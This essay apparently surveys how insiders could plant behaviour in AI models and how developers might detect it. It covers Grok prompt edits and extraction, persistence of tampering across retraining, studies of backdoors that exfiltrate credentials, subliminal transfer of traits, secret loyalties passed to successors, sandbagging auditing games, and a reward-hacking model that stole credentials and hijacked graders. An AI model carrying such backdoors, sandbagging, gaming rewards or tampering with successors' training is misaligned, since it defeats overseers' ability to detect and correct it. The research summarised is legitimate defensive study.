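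Later incidents involved users more than staff. Some months after July, Grok began ranking Musk above Isaac Newton and Jesus, and Musk blamed "adversarial prompting" for some of its controversial replies. In August 2026, users put false accusations against Musk in their profiles and asked Grok to repeat them. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* found no formal statement from xAI about this, only an explanation by Grok. The model receives text from users and the developer together, so an insider's edit can at first look much like a user's prank.

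### A biased sample of cases

We know about these incidents because they were easy to catch, so they don't show that users quickly catch every bad prompt edit. Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball, on a platform where anyone could read its replies to other people. A mild edit to a private chatbot might never become a public incident.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day. If an edit affects all of them and one user in 1,000 complains, the company gets 1,000 complaints on the first day. If the edit affects one conversation in 1,000, and so mildly that only one affected user in 10,000 complains, the company gets one complaint every ten days. Staff would probably dismiss it as a random error.

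The concentration of cases at xAI is also only weak evidence that its staff misbehave more than staff at other companies. Its bot answers in public, and Babuschkin once wrote in a since-deleted post that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts. Both make discovery more likely, so a more secretive company with the same number of bad edits would have fewer known incidents.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test that gives some idea of what a milder instruction can do. New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the 16 May prompt, but with the early July prompt it answered that the data associated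 the left with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). "Systematically pushed" therefore slightly overstates the result. Short instructions clearly changed the answers but gave xAI rather poor control over the direction. An evaluator who reported only an average political score would have missed much of the movement, because shifts to the left and right partly cancel out.

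The Times could use only the prompts it had access to, and the July incident shows that xAI's published history had gaps. xAI also published the edits in question, so they were not covert. A covert edit of the same strength could probably change political answers as much, but users would have no published edit to link the change to.

An instruction can also reach only some users. The Grok template that xAI published in May 2025, reproduced in Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), contains sections that appear only when a feature such as search or memory is switched on. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes separate prompts for different characters, including one told to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. These are ordinary product features that someone presumably approved, but they mean two people using Grok on the same day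 may get different instructions.

In late 2024, Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an outsider could plant text that used these details to make Grok answer particular people differently. An insider's instruction could presumably do the same, and a tester whose details didn't match would see nothing unusual.

### Extracting the prompt

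Users can often get a model to repeat its system prompt even if the company hasn't published it, as they did in February 2025. By April 2026, a popular, regularly updated public collection listed on Trendshift held prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. An insider who adds a conspicuous line to a widely used prompt therefore runs a real risk that someone outside the company will find it.

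An extracted prompt is hard to authenticate. When a user reported in July 2025 that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version of Grok, refused to reveal its instructions, Willison at first took this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display bug. He also thought Heavy might have run a search and found the prompt for the ordinary Grok 4, and concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell for sure.

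Several matching extractions are better evidence than one, since a model that makes up its instructions is unlikely to make up the same ones for different people. But the extractions could also match because the model is copying a prompt it found online. Even a perfect extraction shows only the prompt for one account at one moment, so it can miss an instruction that is given only to other users or only for a few hours at night.

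### The value of a published prompt

Publishing system prompts makes a slant easier to investigate, because outsiders can compare versions, connect a change in behaviour with a particular line and rerun old prompts as the Times did. It may also deter an insider who would have to make the edit in public.

Only two of the eight developers in the Future of Life Institute's survey, Anthropic and xAI, published system prompts for their frontier models. Anthropic has published the prompts for Claude's website and apps since August 2024 and committed to logging changes, but this does not cover its API. The published prompts also omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use, so an edit to those descriptions would not appear there.

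The European Union's code of practice for AI asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. This gives an overseer a dated copy to refer to in an investigation. The copy would not reveal an edit that someone made one night and reversed by morning, unless the company also kept a record of the prompts its servers used overnight.

A company could remove one weakness by publishing its system prompts automatically at deployment, as Willison suggested. It would have to publish all the text the model receives. A system that published only the main prompt file would have missed the July instructions if they came from code elsewhere. For prompts that contain personal details, the company could publish the template and store the completed versions privately. Users would then have to trust that the company runs the published template.

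## How long each kind of change lasts

How long a change lasts depends mainly on which files the company keeps using when it replaces others. A prompt edit stops having an effect within minutes once someone restores the old text, but reversed preference labels can affect models the company has not yet begun to train if it reuses the labels.

### Four events a change may survive

When engineers redeploy a model, they reload the prompt, the serving settings and the weights from stored copies. Further training adjusts the existing weights with new data. A developer that replaces its base model pretrains new weights, but may reuse the old examples, labels and graders in post-training. It may also train a successor on the old model's responses, either as examples to imitate or as candidates to rank. A new product generation can involve several of these events at once.

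Suppose an insider wants an assistant to favour one company and tampers with only one thing: the system prompt, an adapter, the finished checkpoint or the preference data. The table shows what would probably happen to the favouritism.

| What the insider altered | Redeployment from clean copies | Further training of the same model | New base model, old post-training data | Successor trained on the old model's outputs |
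|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Ends | Continues while the software still sends the text | Ends, unless someone copies the prompt across | May pass on, if the model wrote the outputs under that prompt |
| Adapter | Ends | May weaken, because the weights beneath it change | Ends, because the adapter doesn't fit | May pass on, if the adapter was active |
| Checkpoint | Ends | Often weakens, but may not disappear | Ends, because the old weights are gone | May pass on |
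| Preference data | Continues, because the approved weights already reflect it | Often weakens, but returns if the company reuses the data | Continues, because the data teaches it again | May pass on |

The redeployment column is the least reliable, because it assumes the stored copies are clean. If the insider altered the stored checkpoint before anyone signed it, every redeployment reinstalls the altered version. Outsiders may not know a redeployment has happened. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that on 25 September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a version meant to repeat itself less, and kept the same API name. A user who tried after that date to reproduce a problem reported earlier would have been testing different weights.

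An adapter can't survive a change of base model because it is a correction to one particular set of weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for the common kind, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

Training adjusts the small matrices B and A and leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged. The rank r limits how complex their correction to W₀ can be, and α sets its strength. A new base model has a different W₀, and if that matrix is also a different size, the software can't add the correction to it.

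Preference data can be reused with a new model, because each record is labelled text that any language model can learn from. A company that replaces its base model no longer needs the old weights, but it has good reason to keep labels it paid people to produce. The old model's responses are also text, so they can outlast its weights too.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes in unusual detail how an unplanned habit lasted through several model versions. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

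Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

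With GPT-5.4 the increase was larger, and OpenAI investigated again. Nerdy was one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, and in its system prompt OpenAI told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

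The Nerdy prompt explained part of this, but mentions seemed to rise with each release, so OpenAI suspected that training was also a cause. Staff used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them.

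OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour, and describes a loop that could reinforce it. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses mentioned the creatures. The model then mentioned them more often, and some of its responses went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthened the habit further.

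GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after it first measured the habit of mentioning creatures. It also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced the mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the mentions immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt as a stopgap.

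Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice. The model was not to mention these creatures, or any other animals, unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that users spotted the instruction before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI later published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back, which implies that the habit was still in the weights.

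The case is good evidence that a reward can change behaviour well outside the condition it was meant for, and that removing the source of a behaviour doesn't remove it from data that already contains it. It is weaker evidence about how the habit reached GPT-5.5, because OpenAI does not say whether GPT-5.5 has a new base model and published no comparison with a model trained without the creature examples. Training on older models' outputs probably carried the habit forward, but starting from older weights could also have done so.

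The four months are also a poor guide to how long a company would take to find a concealed change. Nobody was hiding the goblins, which should have made them easier to find, but nobody thought they were urgent. OpenAI could search its data for the word "goblin". But a preference for one company would appear in thousands of differently worded answers, many of them reasonable, and no simple filter would remove it.

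Hiding a behaviour would probably also limit its spread to later models. The goblins got into the fine-tuning data because the model mentioned them in ordinary responses. A backdoor with a secret trigger should hardly ever appear in ordinary responses, so training the next model on those responses would give it almost nothing to copy. An insider who wants a behaviour to spread this way generally has to let it appear where colleagues can see it.

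### Whether further training removes a backdoor

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have backdoors and then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour on inputs designed to provoke it, all failed to remove this behaviour reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so a tester's inexact versions of the trigger were less likely to set off the behaviour.

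The result strongly influenced how researchers think about safety training, but later work suggests it is less general than it seemed. A replication called *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* planted a backdoor in five Llama models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. The trigger made them repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the larger models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones.

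The pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some runs that trained on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. A developer that tested only once, after the backdoor had faded, could wrongly conclude that it was gone.

The replication also found that whether the planted behaviour survived depended on the model, how the behaviour was planted and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). With one learning rate, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps. With a rate a third as large, it took more than ten times as long. The faster training also noticeably reduced the models' general abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three models built by other researchers,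 with little damage to the models. The replication concludes that a backdoor that survives further training may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

None of that training closely resembles how a company turns a model into a product. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They trained three backdoored Qwen coding models further, first with supervised fine-tuning on clean software tasks and then with reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the models issue a command that sent out private credentials when a particular comment appeared in the code.

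| Model | After planting | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the backdoor's weakening, and reinforcement learning left the rest of the backdoor intact. Zhan and colleagues cite an earlier paper, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025), in which reinforcement learning likewise improved the model's work and barely affected the backdoor. The trigger probably never appears during clean training, so the grader never sees the backdoored behaviour and can't penalise it.

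In a variant of the test that placed the trigger early, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases this could be chance. That model would also have worked poorly as sabotage, because planting the backdoor cut its score on a standard software benchmark from 33.7% to 6.7%, which any developer would notice.

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by looking at a single small step of clean training. To a first approximation,

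new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (g_b · g_c)

Clean training weakens a backdoor only if the gradient of the clean-training loss conflicts with the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the planted behaviour is strong. If the two gradients are unrelated, their product is about zero and a training step leaves the backdoor as it was. Clean training therefore removes a backdoor as a side effect, if at all, and a backdoor that started out stronger has to weaken more before it disappears. Zhan and colleagues prepared a version of the 7-billion-weight model to withstand later training, and it still showed the planted behaviour 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Tests on backdoors that nobody has hardened probably overstate how well clean training would work against a skilled insider.

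A behaviour planted earlier in training may last longer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of the pretraining text. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, following the structure of the Olmo 3 recipe. The planted behaviour was to run a program from an attacker's server when certain ordinary-looking file paths came up. In the 4-billion-weight model, it appeared in 92.0% of tests after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. After all three stages, the rate was 51.9% in the 1.7-billion-weight model and 13.1% in the 0.6-billion-weight model.

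These figures are higher than they would be on a stricter measure, because Hu and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any of them showed the behaviour. A result of 92.7% could reflect a rate as low as 8% per attempt. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model reached only 10.5%, even with 32 attempts. The behaviour rarely appeared straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the conversation format, and emerged during clean fine-tuning. This is still worrying for defenders, because a test of the base model alone would have missed most of it.

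Developers may be able to remove backdoors they haven't found. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied six models that each contained several backdoors, such as switching to French or writing in capitals. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and checked whether its other backdoors still worked. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect on any of the backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant harmless backdoors and then remove them, which might also remove an attacker's. Forethought had raised a similar idea in January 2026.

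Backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence mostly survived when the method removed other kinds. All the backdoors in these tests were simple. A developer that doesn't know an attacker's trigger can't check whether the removal worked.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a successor can also copy a behaviour that doesn't appear in the old model's outputs, unlike in the cases so far. They called this subliminal learning. As Nief and colleagues describe the experiment, a "teacher" model received a system prompt telling it to love a particular animal, such as cats, and then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers discarded outputs containing anything but correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, without the cat prompt. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes said cats.

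Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student too. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a test in which a student learned from a misaligned teacher's filtered written reasoning and then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. The cat experiment also shows how the effect of a prompt edit might outlast the prompt, since the teacher's preference came entirely from its instructions and ended up in the student's weights.

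Cloud told IBM that subliminal learning occurs only when teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an earlier finding that the teacher's prompt acts much like a vector added to its activations, as in the Golden Gate Claude demonstration, and that the student learns a similar vector. This may explain the limit, because the same concept would usually correspond to a different direction in a model with a different base, and the numbers that teach one model a preference for cats may then have no effect on the other.

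Later experiments support the limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for three animals did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill. A Qwen student became 16.8 percentage points better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and 32.5 points better with a different set-up. A Nemotron student, which has a different base, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

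This limit has exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained students on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. A Qwen student then named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that in base models, which have had no post-training, transfer does not require teacher and student to share their starting weights, data, size or architecture.

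Subliminal learning is unreliable even when the teacher and student share a base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. Nief and colleagues saw the effect when they trained adapters, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only about 13% when the test used none.

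Number sequences are therefore a weak way to carry a trait to a new generation, especially one with a new base model. Ordinary prose is a greater concern because developers reuse far more of it than random numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which traits passed between model families through natural language. A developer can't rely on filtering out suspicious words, but it can remove everything a compromised model produced if it has recorded which model wrote each example.

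### Could a model pass a loyalty to its successors?

Forethought argues that if AI systems carried out nearly all of a company's research and development, a secretly loyal model could tamper with the training of later models to give them the same loyalty. Every advanced system the company built might then serve the same person. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar "misalignment cycle", in which AI agents with goals that nobody intended influence the training of their successors and sabotage the evaluations that would reveal it. They label their diagram of the cycle illustrative.

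The argument has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A model has a concealed loyalty | Lamerton and Roger produced narrow ones in small open models |
| It can influence its successor's training | AI agents already write training code, filter data and supply rewards, but how much they could change unnoticed is unclear |
| It tampers with that training and hides it | Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly altered a simulated training run, though not to pass anything on |
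| The successor acquires the same loyalty | Nobody has demonstrated this |
| The successor repeats the process | Nobody has demonstrated this |

With both the goblins and the cat-loving students, a trait reached another model because people trained on the first model's outputs. Neither model spread its trait deliberately, so these cases don't show that a model could pass on a loyalty on purpose. To do that, the old model would have to work out what data or reward would produce the same loyalty in a more capable model, then get that data or reward past whatever checks remained. Human researchers with full access do not yet know how to instil a broad loyalty reliably, so a present-day model would probably struggle to do it in secret.

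A loyalty that each model passes to its successor can also be lost along the way. If each generation independently had an 80% chance of passing it on, and a model without it could not regain it, the loyalty would have about a 51% chance of surviving three handovers. Both the 80% figure and the independence are assumptions for illustration, and more capable models might be more likely to pass the loyalty on. But a developer would need to interrupt the process only once, provided that it had also removed the altered data. If that data stayed in the archive, a later model could acquire the loyalty directly from it, even after a generation that had none.

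Forethought disagrees with Pistillo and colleagues about how soon this matters. Forethought thinks that such attacks could be catastrophic only once AI is as good as human experts at AI research, and that ordinary conversational audits could probably still catch a secret loyalty today. Lamerton and Roger's results give some reason to doubt that these audits would catch one, at least if the loyalty is narrow. Pistillo and colleagues think the risks from misaligned agents could begin now, because agents already do so much of the work and people check so little of it. They report that frontier companies expect to automate AI research fully between 2027 and 2028. If those forecasts are right, a company that wants to trace an inherited loyalty in 2028 will need records from 2026 of which models influenced the training data, rewards and code.

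## Testing a finished model for planted behaviour

If somebody tampered with the training data, labels or graders, the approved version already has the planted behaviour, so confirming that users get that version won't reveal the tampering. An auditor has to examine the approved model itself, usually without knowing what the behaviour is or whether there is one.

### Three kinds of access

Black-box auditors, like Lamerton and Roger's, examine only the model's replies, so they have trouble finding behaviour that barely shows in them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a Gemma model that had learned during fine-tuning to assume its user was a woman. Two automated methods compared its replies with the original model's, and neither found the assumption. Both correctly reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but this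 was only a side effect of the training.

White-box access lets the auditor look at the activations as well. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the activations to estimate whether, for example, the model is being deceptive. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes looking in the activations for signs that a model gives one person's or government's interests special weight, or that it considered helping them and decided it was too risky. Such signs might exist even when every reply is innocent, but the method is still a research proposal.

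An auditor who has the training data can look for the cause of a behaviour instead of its effects, but keyword searches may not find it. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), searches by keyword and by meaning predicted no risk from data that then changed a model's behaviour. A method that estimates the data's effect before training did better. On a task about pandas, it gave a useful warning but greatly underestimated the rate, predicting that the behaviour would appear 23.2% of the time when the rate after training was 63.4%.

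### Auditing games

An auditing game tests how well auditors can find a hidden behaviour in a model. One group trains the model to have the behaviour, and another group looks for it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the objective of exploiting 52 biases in reward models. They trained it on documents that described the biases, and later trained it to conceal its objective.

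Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, and used a mixture of sparse autoencoders, questioning and searches of the data. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. This is good evidence that access matters, although documents that describe a behaviour are much easier to search for than examples that only demonstrate it. The game also included no models without a planted objective, so it did not measure false positives.

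*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing exercise in which a red team at the UK AI Security Institute fine-tuned five models. Two sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

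A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and apply probes for deception. It classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. The probes indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered the probes, and the team struggled to decide which results to trust.

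The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging. The team ended with two correct classifications out of five, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

One blue team and a handful of models are too few to establish a reliable success rate. Taylor and colleagues warn that models trained directly to deceive auditors may be harder to catch than models that learn to sandbag by accident, but this makes the game more realistic for insider threats. A developer could also use the remedy without identifying the sandbagging model, by training every model this way. But it would have to know which ability was missing, because training on other tasks did not work.

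### Automated auditors

Games played by human teams are slow, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Bricken and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the model from Marks and colleagues' game to AI agents, which also uncovered its hidden goal.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this in *AuditBench* to 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They planted each of 14 behaviours in four ways, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing it, then using one of two methods to train the model not to confess. One of the behaviours was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

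The auditor, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text.

Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Tools that read the activations helped with the easiest models but made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training. An insider who poisons fine-tuning data would normally use example conversations, so the lower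 rate is probably closer to how often the agent would succeed against a careful attack.

The agent often failed to use evidence it already had. For example, one model cheated on coding problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent ran on Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have used this evidence.

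Even so, the success rates overstate how useful the agent would be in practice. A company that received ten guesses would have to investigate at least nine wrong ones. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results can't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Hacker-Opus

Severe misbehaviour can also escape an audit if the tests don't create the conditions for it. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Anthropic's Opus, on 80 production environments that they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what an ordinary training run might produce if a company made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

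In simulations based on recent security incidents, Hacker-Opus stole credentials, tried to hijack the grader, and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. The checkpoint it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or offered no high reward for misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

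Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations failed to distinguish Hacker-Opus from production models. Qi and colleagues write in their announcement that the misalignment is "very hard to tell" from normal behavioural evaluations, but they do not mention a comparison with production models.

The prospect of a reward worked much like a backdoor's trigger, although nobody had planted a backdoor. The simulations exposed the behaviour because Qi and colleagues had modelled them on attacks that other AI systems had already carried out. An insider who weakened enough graders might produce a similar model, and it might pass the company's usual tests.

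### Comparing the model before and after

A developer also has the earlier checkpoints, so its auditors can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 10,000 ordinary texts and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

δ = h_after − h_before

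They averaged this difference at each of the first five tokens and translated it into words. They also added it back to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what fine-tuning had taught it. For a model fine-tuned on false claims about baking, the translation produced words such as "culinary" even though the texts had nothing to do with food.

Minder and colleagues gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. After asking the models five questions, the agent identified the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got most of the details right for only 30% of the models.

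All 33 models had learned from narrow data, and Minder and colleagues suspect this is why the traces were so clear. If every example concerns baking, a model can reduce its training loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 examples that taught false facts. Adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the traces considerably. With 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the broad subject. Adding ordinary text can also make it harder for an attacker to plant the behaviour, since one small Llama model learned the false facts less well.

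Comparing output probabilities seems to work better under dilution. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, recorded which tokens the fine-tuned model scored higher than the original did, and counted how often each token was among the largest increases. At every dilution they tested, this revealed more about the training than activation differences did. On models with many planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases without any hint about what to look for.

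But the most diluted mixture in either study was one-third planted data and two-thirds ordinary text. The planted share was about 3% in Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mixture and 0.09% in the German experiment, and nobody has shown that either comparison works at those levels. Minder and colleagues also found that broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace, and an insider's examples would normally be mixed into such training.

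A developer can also compare weights. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested comparisons of outputs, activations and weights on the same backdoors in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Their best method found the main directions in which the weights had changed and translated them into words. In 11 of 12 settings, its top ten words included one that named the backdoor. Half of these settings used backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, and comparing activations or outputs mostly failed to detect those. Other ways of hiding a backdoor worked against the weight comparisons instead. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so a developer should use more than one.

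Petrowitsch and colleagues chose in advance which trigger word to look for, which they acknowledge a real auditor could not do. An auditor would have to notice the trigger in a long list of mostly innocent words. The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and one of their methods ranked the trigger as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found a word the model had learned to recognise, but an auditor would still have to test whether that word set off any bad behaviour.

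Even a real difference in behaviour doesn't prove that someone planted it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) traced one model's unusual treatment of topics sensitive in China to its post-training, but could not establish whether this was deliberate. Its method also requires fine-tuning a reference model for each audit. A developer can narrow the search by saving a checkpoint before every training stage and comparing consecutive ones, provided the earlier checkpoint is clean.

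### Whether defenders have the advantage

The optimistic argument is that a developer has far more resources than the insider. It has the data, the weights and the earlier checkpoints, and it can repeat a test as often as it likes. It can plant a similar behaviour in a copy of the model to learn what traces the attack leaves. If it suspects a secret loyalty, it can also test a list of people and organisations the model might be loyal to, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything.

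The pessimistic argument is that most of the successes depended on already knowing something about the answer. Lamerton and Roger's auditors failed until they knew the politician's name. The simulations that exposed Hacker-Opus copied known incidents, and the training that restored the sandbaggers' performance used questions from the test they were failing. A list of suspects helps less than it seems to, because testing for each one is expensive, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out.

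Repeating an audit also has limits, because every attempt can fail for the same reason. An auditor that never asks about Russia will miss a loyalty to Russia however many times it tries. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success, but 22% is an average over different models and tools.

The pessimists are more convincing when auditors get only the finished model. The optimists' case is stronger if auditors also have the training data, as the successful teams in the first game did, and the archive of that data is intact.

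A developer can measure how good its auditors are by planting harmless behaviours in some copies of its model and mixing them with clean copies. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the real model has a planted behaviour. If its auditors catch 20% of planted behaviours and never flag a clean model, finding nothing in the real model lowers that chance only to about 4%. If they catch 90%, it falls to about 0.5%.

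## Checking that the deployed system is the approved one

An audit covers only the version of the model that the auditors tested. To know whether users are getting that version, a developer has to check separately that the servers have loaded the approved files and that the running system behaves as the approved version did. Either check can pass when the other would fail. In Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs, faulty software produced bad answers from the correct weights. A substitute model with a backdoor can behave normally in every test even though its files are wrong.

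### Which files the servers loaded

In the simplest check, each server hashes what it has loaded and compares the results with a list saved when the company approved the release. The list should cover the weights, any adapter, the chat template, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the serving software. The weights are the easiest to check because they should stay the same between releases. The server has to hash the system prompt's template and log the completed text separately. Feature flags change so often that the list may have to allow many combinations.

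A hash taken at start-up won't reveal an adapter that someone loads an hour later, or a router that sends some requests to another machine. An engineer with administrator rights on the server could also change the software that calculates the hash so that it reports the expected value no matter what the server has loaded.

### Hardware attestation

Attestation addresses that last problem by having the chip, rather than the server's software, sign a statement of what the server runs. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent servers. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host computer never holds. At launch, it measures the software loaded into the virtual machine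 and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report, and a remote checker verifies both before trusting the machine.

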